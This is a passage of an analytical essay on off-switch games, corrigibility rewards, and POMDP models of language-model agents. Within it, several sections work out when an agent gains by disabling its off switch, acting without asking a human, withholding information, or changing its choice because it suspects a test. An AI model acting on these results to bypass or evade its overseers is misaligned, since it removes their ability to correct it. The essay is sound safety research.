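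An agent that correctly understood the shared-payoff game would avoid the hideout, because it wants to learn its goal. Raising the chance of correction from 10% to 25% increases the value of waiting at the junction from 3.55 to 5.19. The danger comes from an agent that treats its current objective as final or models the correction wrongly.

This is also why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent that expected a shutdown could hide in the factory where it worked and incur no penalty, since hiding would leave it more able to pursue every auxiliary goal than being switched off. The 2022 experiments also included an agent that received a penalty for gains and a bonus for losses. It behaved just like the AUP agent, but neither grid gave it any way to escape correction.

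*Conservative Agency* includes a grid with an off switch that the agent can disable, and model-free AUP fails there. It compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable it, so disabling it looks like a minor change. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, avoiding shutdown is worth 250, but the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli propose predicting the effects several steps ahead instead.

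The 2022 results also don't show how to train an agent to have a desirable motivation. Turner and colleagues say that a formal description of the motivation is not enough for developers to know how to do this.

### The original off-switch game

In the delayed game, the human eventually gives the assistant all the information it needs, but in many settings the human can only approve or refuse a particular action. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot in *The Off-Switch Game* that can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The human and the robot share the same payoff, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

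In the directory problem, a user who knows which kind of directory it is approves only the deletion of scratch copies. Asking is therefore worth 0.5, the same as seeing the state, while neither deleting at once nor stopping is worth more than 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information without a penalty for asking, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch.

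The result depends on the human being a good judge. Suppose the user answers wrongly in a fraction $e$ of cases. Asking is then worth $0.5-5.5e$, so once $e$ exceeds 1/11, the agent does better to stop without asking. An agent certain that the directory is a scratch copy would delete it without asking if there were any chance that the user would wrongly refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

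*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models human error so that mistakes are most likely when little is at stake. It concludes that a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a model where the human communicates a preference before the robot chooses. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

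### The File Deletion game

A user may know what she wants but not what the agent has found. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an agent who each see something the other does not. As in the original off-switch game, the human is rational and both share the same payoff, but the paper shows that the agent may now do best by bypassing the off switch.

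In their File Deletion game, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The agent has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
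|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. A user with version 1.0 cannot tell whether approval would give +3 or −5, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 approves, since +5 outweighs −1. The average payoff is $(-1+5)/4=1$.

Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user answers as before, but the agent also gets the +3 that a user with version 1.0 would have refused. The average payoff is $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$, and Garber and colleagues show that this pair of policies is the only optimal one. Running legacy code without asking still yields −1 on version 2.0, but always asking would too.

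If the agent could send the user one message saying which kind of code it had, she could approve exactly the two good combinations. Always asking would then give a payoff of 2. In this game, the agent has a reason to bypass her only because it cannot send that message.

### Who should decide

The original game is a special case in which the agent's observation is redundant, meaning that it gives no further information about the state once the human's observation is known. Garber and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always asks if its own observations are redundant, and one in which it never asks if the human's are. In both cases, the better-informed side can make the decision even if it doesn't see the whole state.

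These extremes suggest that informing the human more should make the agent ask more often, but it can have the opposite effect. In a second version of the game, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B, again with all combinations equally likely:

| User's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0. The agent's best policy is then to always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, she should refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1, and the agent's best policy is to run type A without asking. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked.

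The change comes from the combination of version 1.1 and type A, which causes a loss of 2. As long as the user refused on 1.1, asking prevented that loss. Once she approves on 1.1, asking about type A no longer prevents it and still gives up the gain of 1 on version 1.0.

Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less often. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. Its help always benefits a novice, but for an expert it is worth −4 if there are few bugs, −1 if there are some and +2 if there are many. The agent sees how many bugs there are, and the programmer knows her own skill. The agent should ask unless there are many bugs. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should fix the bugs in both cases without asking, because the expert's possible gain of 2 exceeds her possible loss of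 1. The chance that it asks falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Adding communication is also an unreliable remedy unless the agent can describe everything it sees. In one family of games, the agent has three possible observations. It always asks when it cannot send an informative message. With two messages, it asks only about the two rare observations and acts alone on the common one, so the chance of asking can be arbitrarily small. With three messages, it can again ask every time. The average payoff across these three cases rises from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25.

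In an optimal pair, the human can also learn something from being asked. In the File Deletion game, she learns from a question that the code is modern. The surprising results do not depend on this signal, because Garber and colleagues find the same effects when the human ignores it. A human who ignores it can even get a lower payoff after receiving better information, which could give an agent a reason to withhold that information from her.

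Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human could be a safety problem even when it raises a payoff she shares, because the payoff in such a model may not capture all of her preferences. An agent could also be wrong about how much the human knows, and acting alone would still be optimal under its model. The examples are good evidence that a shared goal does not guarantee deference, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise.

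The model has only one round and assumes that both sides know the structure of the game. It also includes no penalty for using the human's attention. In the directory problem, an agent that is 99% sure it has found a scratch copy gains only 0.10 by asking a perfect judge, so it would delete without asking if a question carried a larger penalty. Finding an optimal pair of policies is NP-hard, so real agents may not behave as the examples predict.

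### Rewarding deference directly

A designer could instead reward the agent for asking, regardless of what either side knows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes this approach and extends it to several rounds. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper adopts five conditions from earlier work: the agent shuts down when asked, does not interfere with its off switch, does not seek its own shutdown, creates only sub-agents that are also corrigible, and otherwise pursues its task.

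Nayebi first argues that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a certain class of POMDPs. In these POMDPs, the agent can switch itself off and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice any genuine reward. An agent that maximises total reward will rewire at the first opportunity, and it will not switch itself off as long as continuing is worth more than 0. The proof uses the belief MDP, where these comparisons hold whatever the agent believes about the hidden state.

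Much of this follows from how the class is defined. No human in the model asks for shutdown, so the proof shows only that the agent would not choose to switch itself off. The proof also assumes that the agent values a rewired reward as much as a genuine one. A designer who gave the agent a goal about the world rather than the reward signal could reject that assumption.

In place of a single reward, Nayebi adds up five, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5$. In order, they reward:

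1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. sending only true messages
4. having little impact, measured by a version of AUP that uses the agent's beliefs
5. doing the task, with a value between $-B$ and $B$

In one round, waiting instead of acting raises the first part of the total by $2\alpha_1$ and lowers the other parts by at most $2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5$. If $\alpha_1$ is large enough to outweigh that loss, the best policy always waits, and similar comparisons show that it also tells the truth and keeps its impact low.

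An agent with these rewards would always ask in the File Deletion game. If its language also let it tell the user what kind of code it had, the payoff would be the full 2. Otherwise, always asking would give 1 instead of 7/4. These rewards make the agent defer regardless of who knows what, which the shared payoff alone could not do. But the agent defers because the designer has given deference the largest weight, so the theorem mainly shows how large that weight must be. The proof also assumes that some truthful message always reduces the impact penalty to zero, which may be impossible for a task that changes the world.

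### Several rounds and their price

Over several rounds, the agent must ask for approval before every action, and every sub-agent must inherit the same five rewards. Theorem 3 allows for errors in learning the rewards and in planning. The chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or causes a forbidden impact within $T$ rounds is at most

$$\varepsilon_\gamma\,C_\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

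The factor $\varepsilon_\gamma$ measures the errors, and $C_\Delta$ gets smaller as the safety margins get larger. A safety margin is the amount by which the safer choice wins in one round. With no errors, the chance of failure is zero, even though the agent cannot see the state.

This requires the margin in each round to exceed anything the agent could gain later by breaking a rule now, so the agent must care very little about the future. Nayebi says suitable weights exist for a discount factor below 1/3 in the best case. Because the weights must also decrease in order, the first four add up to more than four times the fourth, which lowers the limit to 1/9. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards but does not show that the margins would still be large enough.

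Such heavy discounting makes the bound grow quickly. A mistake in the tenth round barely affects the discounted total, so a planner can make one and still be very close to optimal. With $\gamma=0.1$ and ten rounds, the sum in the formula is about 1.1 billion. The bound is useful only if the errors are smaller than the margins by a similar factor.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent breaks no rules, the chance that the meter exceeds $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. Over ten rounds, this bound still allows a 96% chance of exceeding 0.9.

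Corrigibility does not by itself make an agent beneficial. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and a careless overseer approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent produces −2. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes an overseer who refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, given what she has seen and heard. Over several rounds, the guarantee of net benefit also requires the expected task value to be at least $B$ after every safe history. Since $B$ is the highest possible value, the agent must already be doing the task perfectly, and the formula then allows no error.

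Checking an agent after someone has tampered with it is harder still. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proposed check covers only a limited number of steps. It runs many simulations and accepts the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4. An agent that broke the rules in one run out of a thousand would usually pass, although the definition of safety requires that an agent never break them.

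For current language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability a model assigns to a stop token, and truthfulness by checking the model's statements against retrieved facts. The paper does not test whether rewards learned from such measurements would be accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

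## How language-model agents are written down as POMDPs

The proofs so far take the decision process as given. For a language-model agent, researchers usually specify it in a paragraph near the start of a paper, where they list the parts of a POMDP before describing a benchmark or a training method. These paragraphs show what the researchers assume the agent can see, what it remembers and what counts as one action, but they are often less precise than the theorems require.

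### A full definition

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, give one of the more complete definitions in an appendix. They build world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, and write the environment as

$$\mathcal M=(S,A,T,R,\Omega,O)$$

These are the hidden states, actions, transition function, rewards, observations and observation function of an ordinary POMDP. Every action and observation is a string of natural language. The agent acts on a belief state, which Zhao and colleagues approximate with a text containing the task description and as many recent observations, actions and rewards as fit in the model's context. They do not compute a probability distribution over $S$, and the model might or might not work out from the text how probable each hidden state is.

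The list has no starting distribution, and the Bayes update cannot begin without one. In the directory problem with at most two checks, an agent that initially gives scratch a 50% chance should check, while one that gives it a 30% chance should stop at once, even though both have the same $S$, $A$, $T$, $R$, $\Omega$ and $O$. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) is one of the few agent papers to include a starting distribution.

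The rest of Zhao and colleagues' paper is less strict than the appendix. The main text does not distinguish observations from states, according to a footnote. In ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science, the model is given recent steps and the last description of each room it visited. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it is given only the current page. Clicking "< Prev" on a product page usually leads back to a list of search results that the product page does not contain, though the model can still recognise the right kind of page because the test is multiple choice. The same definition therefore covers a model with memory in ScienceWorld and one without it in WebShop.

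### What the hidden state contains

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines each part of the POMDP for a coding agent. The hidden state is the complete software environment, including the file system, source code and running processes. An action is a command string, and an observation is the command's output, including any errors and the exit code, which signals success or failure. The agent chooses its next command based on the whole history, and any reward comes at the end.

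Customer-service agents also must find out what the user wants. In *τ-bench* (2024), the agent can read and change a company's database only through tools, and a second language model plays the customer. That model follows an instruction the agent never sees, so the instruction is part of the hidden state, as the goal is in an assistance game. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy in a Complex Dynamic Environment?* (2025) describes the database tools as deterministic and the customer's replies as random. Each reply may reveal more of the instruction, so asking the customer a question works like a check in the directory problem.

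Other people can change the hidden state too. *τ²-Bench* (2025) gives tools to both the agent and the user, so when a customer has no mobile data, for example, both can affect whether the problem gets fixed. It models them as players in a decentralised POMDP, each with its own observations. An ordinary POMDP can instead treat the other person as part of the environment, but the state must then include that person's plans, since these affect what happens next.

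*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) treats the millions of files, service settings and system logs in a company workspace as the state. The paper considers several copies of an agent trying out different plans in one live workspace. If one copy deletes a file, the others find it missing, although nothing in their own histories explains why.

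The state could also include whether the environment is a test. None of the definitions discussed here has a variable for this, but *Δτ-Bench* (2026) has a similar one, the tool version, which stays fixed throughout a run and determines which tool calls work. A test variable would also stay fixed. Suppose an agent in the directory problem cares only about real damage, and a test disk is a disposable copy, so deleting "live" data there does no harm. After one favourable check, deleting is then better than stopping if the agent thinks a test is more than about 43% likely. Apparent signs of a test could therefore change its choice, even if they revealed nothing about the directory.

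### Where the label and the mathematics part

*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its setting a POMDP but defines it as $(S,A,P,R,\gamma)$, the usual tuple for an MDP. The agent receives an observation $s_t$ from $S$, and the next observation follows $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. Neither the main text nor the appendices define a separate hidden state or an observation function.

Taken literally, the formula means that the probability of each possible next text depends only on the latest text and action. But in ALFWorld, a test environment that simulates household tasks, an agent might put an apple in a fridge, leave and come back. What it sees when it opens the fridge depends on its earlier actions, and a description of the closed fridge may not mention the apple. The paper's policy uses the full history, which would be unnecessary if the formula were accurate. The paper's prompts for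 predicting the next observation also include the last two observation–action pairs.

The training method worked despite the loose definition. Adding the prediction tasks raised a small model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% to 77.4%, and the method does not require knowing the hidden state. But this definition alone is not enough to apply a theorem about POMDPs.

Similar mismatches appear in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), *AgentGym-RL* (2025), *From Novice to Expert* (2024), *daVinci-Agency* (2026) and *SWE-Master* (2026):

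| Paper | Label | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* | POMDP | The next observation depends only on the last observation and action |
| *AgentGym-RL* | POMDP | The policy acts on the state itself, which should be hidden |
| *From Novice to Expert* | POMDP | The transcript is the environment's state, so nothing is hidden |
| *daVinci-Agency* | MDP | The agent "observes the current state" of a whole software project |
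| *SWE-Master* | None | The history the agent reads includes past states, with all file contents |

The definition in *daVinci-Dev* (2026) never uses the term POMDP, but it includes a repository, a function that generates observations from the repository, and a policy that depends on the conversation history.

An MDP label can also be correct. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), the states of the MDP are interaction histories, which the agent can always see. If $b_h$ is the belief that follows from history $h$, the probability of the next observation is

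$$\Pr(o\mid h,a)=\sum_s b_h(s)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)$$

This is an exact, fully observed decision process. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a distribution like the one on the left, without mentioning the sum over hidden states. This is convenient for training because developers can sample observations by running the environment. The formula on the left predicts as well as the one on the right, but it does not show what the agent is uncertain about.

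### When the context no longer holds the history

This assumes that the agent can read its whole history. Long runs produce more text than the context can hold, so developers drop the oldest steps or replace them with a summary. *MAGMA-GEN* allows for this by writing the agent's memory as $m=f(h)$, where $h$ is the history and the function $f$ may cut, summarise or search it. The agent then no longer remembers everything it has done and observed, so it lacks perfect recall.

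Suppose the context in the directory problem keeps only the latest result and the agent may check as often as it likes. The agent then can't tell a first favourable result from a second. If it deletes after any favourable result, it loses about 0.43 on average, and if it always checks again, it never deletes anything. Its best fixed rule is to stop at once, which has a value of 0. If it could remember every result, it could achieve about 0.155.

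The agent's correct belief depends on its policy as well as on the evidence, so better arithmetic would not solve this problem. A single favourable result in the context justifies a belief of 0.85 if it was the first result, and 0.97 if it followed another favourable one that has since been lost. The correct belief is an average of the two, weighted by how often the agent's policy leads to each case. But the belief MDP assumes that an agent's prospects from a given belief are the same regardless of how it reached that belief. The proof that an agent can replace its history with a belief and do just as well does not cover an agent that is missing part of that history.

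The instructions an agent retains also depend on what developers keep in its context. Zhao and colleagues always include the task description, which preserves the original instruction. But if a user says halfway through a task that the backups are off limits, a context that keeps only the description and recent steps can lose that restriction.

### Histories, summaries and predictions

The full history is the safest choice of state, since it contains everything the agent could use. But it grows at every step, and a language model may overlook a fact in its context.

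A written summary can be much shorter than the history it replaces without losing anything the agent needs. In the directory problem, for example, the summary can record just the lead of favourable over unfavourable results. Most summaries of a software project have no such guarantee. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* that a model writing a textual state has to choose which facts to restate, and may leave out important ones. If the agent later summarises that summary, it cannot recover the missing facts.

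Selecting the right facts in advance is also hard. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer record that identifies an account, which identifies a policy, which points to an exception. They prove that if each of $D$ such steps has $K$ possible continuations, a model that reads one item at a time needs at most $D+1$ reads, while a model that must choose all its reads beforehand may need a number proportional to $K^D$. With three steps and ten continuations per step, the first model needs at most four reads and the second may need hundreds. An agent with a poor summary can therefore recover with few reads if the information still exists and the agent can go back to it.

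In *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a "belief state" before each action, containing a one-sentence summary, a forecast of whether the next check will pass and the command will run cleanly, and a decision to trust the forecast or abstain. The decision gives a rough idea of the agent's confidence, but the belief state is not a probability distribution over hidden states. During training, the penalty for trusting a wrong forecast is $q/(1-q)$ times the reward for trusting a correct one, so trusting has a positive expected reward only if the forecast is right with probability above $q$. For example, if $q$ is 0.8, the penalty is four times the reward.

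Running the command shows whether the forecast was right, but nothing shows whether the summary was accurate, so the reinforcement learning stage does not train the summary directly. The agent still reads the full history, so a poor summary might mislead it but does not remove any evidence.

The third choice is to define the state by what it predicts. In a predictive-state representation, two histories count as the same state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of actions. Wang, Gao and colleagues use a version of this idea in which a text $Z_t$ should predict the next $K$ outcomes as well as the full history $H_t$ does:

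$$\Pr(\mathbf x\mid H_t,\mathbf a)=\Pr(\mathbf x\mid Z_t,\mathbf a)$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is any sequence of $K$ actions and $\mathbf x$ is the resulting sequence of outcomes, each an observation and a reward. In the directory problem, if the agent assigns probability $b$ to the directory being scratch, the next check is favourable with probability $0.15+0.7b$. This probability is 0.50 before any checks, 0.745 after one favourable result and about 0.83 after two. An agent could store this prediction instead of its belief, without needing to refer to the kind of directory it had found.

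Predictions are easier to test than beliefs because they can be checked against the text that later appears. But a state made of these predictions omits facts that never affect the text. The equation includes rewards, but in their experiments Wang, Gao and colleagues predict a reward only if the environment prints it. In the earlier nine-state case, the agent sees the same observation whatever it does, so every history predicts the same text even though different plans lead to different hidden states. Similarly, if an agent deletes a colleague's file and no later output mentions it, a state that predicts only text need not record the deletion.

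### Tokens and turns

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *SeeUPO* (2026) explains that researchers can treat each token as an action, with all the preceding text as the state, or treat a complete reply as one action. Both descriptions assign the same probability to a reply, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token reply is either 200 choices among 100,000 actions each or one choice among $10^{1000}$ actions.

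The token version suits how a model generates text but fits tool use less well. Within a reply, each action adds one token to the state, but when a tool runs, its output adds a whole block of text at once. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that this irregularity makes it harder during training to estimate how good a state is. *Let It Flow* (2025) adds that most tokens have no effect outside the model, and defines an action as everything the agent writes up to and including a tool call.

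*Stratagem* (2026) points out that turn-level actions also make it easier to assign credit for a reward that comes only at the end, since a run may contain thousands of tokens but only a few dozen turns. *Agent-R1* (2025) uses turns so that the environment can compose each new observation rather than always append text to the old context, which allows the definition to cover cases where the context is cut or summarized.

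The turn is the more natural unit for modeling partial observability, because the agent receives no new evidence about the world while writing a reply. But a turn-level model can still be partially observed. *SeeUPO* calls multi-turn tasks standard MDPs whose state is the environment's state, which a coding agent cannot see.

The choice of time step also changes what a discount factor means. A discount factor of 0.99 per token compounds to about 0.13 over a 200-token turn. Krakovna and Kramar's result on shutdown requires a discount factor close to 1, so whether an agent seems to meet that condition can depend on whether the factor is given per token or per turn.

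### One step or many

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses MDPs and POMDPs to distinguish ordinary training on human preferences from the training of agents. In ordinary training, the only state is the prompt. The model writes one reply, receives one score, and the episode ends. The survey calls this a degenerate, single-step MDP. It models agent training as a POMDP with many steps, in which the world changes and the agent receives observations $o_t=O(s_t)$.

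The two settings differ in the number of steps, but they differ less clearly in what the model can see, because a single chatbot prompt such as "fix this code" can also leave part of the user's goal hidden. The model cannot learn more before it answers, so its best reply is the one with the highest average reward over the goals the user might have.

The survey also has the agent choose its action from the current observation alone. This makes sense if the observation is the whole context, but if it is only the latest tool output, the agent has no memory. The survey simplifies further by assuming that tool calls can change the environment but text actions cannot. In *τ-bench*, however, a message to the customer affects what the customer reveals next, so messages change the state too.

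### Whether the formalism earns its place

Writing an agent down as a POMDP is useful in practice because it separates the state of the environment from the agent's internal state. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) uses one symbol for the hidden environment and another for the agent's internal state, which is its history. The two are easy to confuse when a program explores several possible solutions. Cutting the transcript back to an earlier step restores the agent's history but not the files it has deleted since then. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting the result of each action from read-only searches instead of carrying the action out.

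The formalism also makes it easier to notice when an agent has information it should not have. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) adds planning advice to the agent's prompt, but keeps that advice separate from the observations to make clear that it gives no access to the hidden state.

Almost any interactive task can be written as a POMDP. However the probability of the next message depends on the history, one can define the hidden state as the entire history and the observation as the latest message. Calling an agent a POMDP is therefore almost uninformative until someone specifies the states, the dynamics and the starting distribution. Most of these papers specify only some of them.

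Training arguably supplies the missing starting distribution. Ge and colleagues draw tasks from a fixed collection, and an agent that maximises its average success on them behaves as if that collection were its prior. But this prior may be wrong outside training. For example, if every training task ran in a disposable container, the agent would have no reason to learn that deleting a directory might destroy something a person needs.

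The formalism is most useful for benchmarks, where the designers know the hidden state because they built it. In *τ-bench*, for example, they have both the database and the customer's secret instruction, and can compare the agent's claims with them at any point in the conversation. For an agent on a company's live server, nobody can list the states or write down how they change, or therefore check whether one action's outcome lotteries contain a copy of another's, as the power theorems require.

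## Experiments on whether agents track what they cannot see

Even without a list of possible states, an agent working on a live server may track what it cannot see. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine what an agent must know about its environment to perform well in it, and at first they seem to disagree. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves that an agent good at enough goals reveals its environment's transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, finds that good performance does not in general identify the hidden dynamics, but does require the agent to have a memory that works like a belief.

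### What good performance requires

Suppose one command restarts a stopped service with probability 0.7, another stops it, and neither prints anything. An agent can meet its goal in two ways. If it presses A first, at most 40 of its first 100 restart attempts must succeed. If it presses B first, more than 40 must succeed. An agent that knows the probability presses B. If someone repeats the test with increasing cut-offs, the agent switches to A at about 70, which reveals the restart probability of 0.7.

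The goal is about the service, not what the agent reads, so the agent doesn't need to see whether any restart works and can meet the goal without knowing it. It also doesn't need a plan after the first press, since typing the two commands at random will eventually produce 100 attempts and there is no deadline. If the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, the theorem's bound puts an estimate based on 1,000 attempts within 0.02 of the true value.

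An agent that sees no results cannot have learned the 0.7 from its own observations, so the knowledge would have to come from somewhere else, such as training rewards given by someone who could see the service. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* states that the result does not hold for goals about observations, and that it might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

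In Nayebi's paper, the agent learns which actions will follow and bets on whether the resulting observations will meet some description. For the silent service, the restart probability does not affect the answer to any such bet, so the agent's bets cannot reveal that probability. The two papers are compatible because goals about hidden states can reveal hidden dynamics, even though bets about observations reveal only what the agent expects to observe.

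Such bets can still show that an agent needs a memory. In the directory problem, suppose the last check returned "looks live". If it was the only check, the next one will be favourable with probability 0.255. If two favourable results came before it, the probability is 0.745. An agent that remembers only the latest result must bet the same way in both cases. Whichever way it bets, its chance of winning is on average 33% below the best possible. Any agent that does better must remember more than the latest result. Nayebi proves this for memories and bets in general.

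A simple bet shows only whether the agent considers an event more or less likely than not. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by letting the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds. For example, an agent that prefers the bet to a 70% lottery, but prefers an 80% lottery to the bet, puts the probability between 70% and 80%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the estimate has a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.05. If the agent's choices fall short of the best possible by 1% on average, the bound rises to 0.15.

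Neither paper shows that any particular language model meets these conditions. Both compare an agent with the best possible success rate on a specified family of goals or bets, and nobody can calculate that rate for a live server. A high score on an ordinary benchmark cannot replace this comparison, because the benchmark does not contain those goals. As Nayebi points out, no such theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. The result about hidden dynamics also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false once it can permanently delete data.

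We learn less from the memory result when a language model rereads its whole transcript, because the transcript already distinguishes the two histories in the example. The theorem adds only that the model's bets must depend on the difference, and experiments are needed to check whether they do.

### Three ways to go wrong

An agent in the directory problem can fail to update, for example by still giving scratch a 50% chance after two favourable results. It can fail to seek information, by stopping when a check would be worthwhile. It can also fail to act on a correct belief, by deleting the directory while giving scratch only an 85% chance. Any of these failures could cause a low success rate.

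A high success rate does not prove that an agent's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that events it considers 85% likely happen 85% of the time. With at most two checks, an agent that treated two favourable results as proof would delete in the same cases as one that correctly arrived at a belief of 0.97, so their scores would be the same. Their scores would differ only if the stakes changed. If deleting live data scored −100 instead of −10, deletion would be worthwhile only above a belief of about 0.99. After two favourable results, the calibrated agent would then stop without deleting, while the overconfident one would delete and lose about 2 on average.

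### When an observation does not change the belief

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied failures to update. It collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just read in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In the paper's example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then goes to search for a knife.

Wang and colleagues measured what the agent believed by adding a yes–no question to its history, such as whether a key was in a box. They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" as its next word, then subtracted its preference when it got the same question with no history. Before the agent acted, it favoured either answer only slightly. After it chose an action, but before it saw the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer. Reading the result shifted it slightly towards the right answer, but on average it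 still favoured the wrong one. They call this "belief inertia" and found it both in agents trained on example solutions and in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

After a description of the environment's true state was added to the history, the agents switched to the correct answer and completed more of the tasks. This is good evidence that the agents could often act correctly once they had the right information in words, so acting was not the main problem in these cases. But the description may have included facts the agent had not yet seen, such as where another object was. If so, some of the improvement came from less searching rather than better updating. The 100 cases were chosen because the agent had ignored an observation, so they do not show how often agents update correctly.

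In the proposed remedy, the agent writes three short texts before each action: an estimate of what its last action should have done, a comparison of that estimate with what it observed, and an updated belief. The updated belief replaces the long history in its prompt. The table gives success rates before and after adding this step, on kinds of task that did not appear in training. VirtualHome is another simulation of household activities, and ScienceWorld is the game about elementary science.

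| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before acting | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on example solutions | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Across all tests, the average gain was 10.4 percentage points for trained agents and 3.3 for prompted ones. The prompted model, DeepSeek V3.2, is much larger than the trained models, so its size or the lack of training could explain the smaller gain. Both possibilities matter for deployed agents, which usually run on large models.

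Extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 reflect several times before acting, it wrote more text than with their method (153 tokens against 138) but completed fewer ALFWorld tasks (46.3% against 49.8%). Their method also did better than having the agent repeat the observation before writing its belief.

It is less clear whether the agent benefits from being surprised, as they suggest. In their formulas, the new observation is already in the prompt when the model writes its estimate, so the estimate is not a true forecast. Once the agent used the method, its answers on the yes–no test were also correct on average. But by then the prompt contained the model's written belief, and the model may have read the answer from it.

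### Beliefs that state their uncertainty

A written belief such as "the key is in the drawer" records what the agent considers most likely but not how sure it is. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) labels every claim with a degree of certainty, on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". One language model writes these claims and is not allowed to include plans. A second model chooses the action from the goal, the claims and the latest observation, without seeing the rest of the history. Reinforcement learning trains both models together.

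Singh and colleagues contrast this with methods that keep a single best estimate of the state, among which they include *PABU* and ABBEL, a 2025 method by Lidayan and colleagues in which agents act through beliefs written in ordinary language. They tested *PABU* but not ABBEL. They trained agents on text adventures called Quest and tested them on 200 new games each of Quest, a treasure hunt and a cooking game. The table gives success rates, including those of several reduced versions of their own method:

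| Agent | Average, Qwen2.5-3B | Average, Qwen3-4B | Cooking, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% | 69.0% |
| With only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% | 48.0% |
| With an untrained belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% | 35.5% |
| With an untrained belief model that only summarises | 39.4% | 45.3% | 38.5% |
| *PABU* | 59.5% | 62.7% | 32.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from the full history, with no written belief | 58.3% | 74.0% | 75.5% |

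The method differs from *PABU* in many ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of graded uncertainty. The version with only two labels is a better test because little else changes. It scored 4.5 points lower than the full version with the smaller model and 14 points lower with the larger one, so the finer labels helped.

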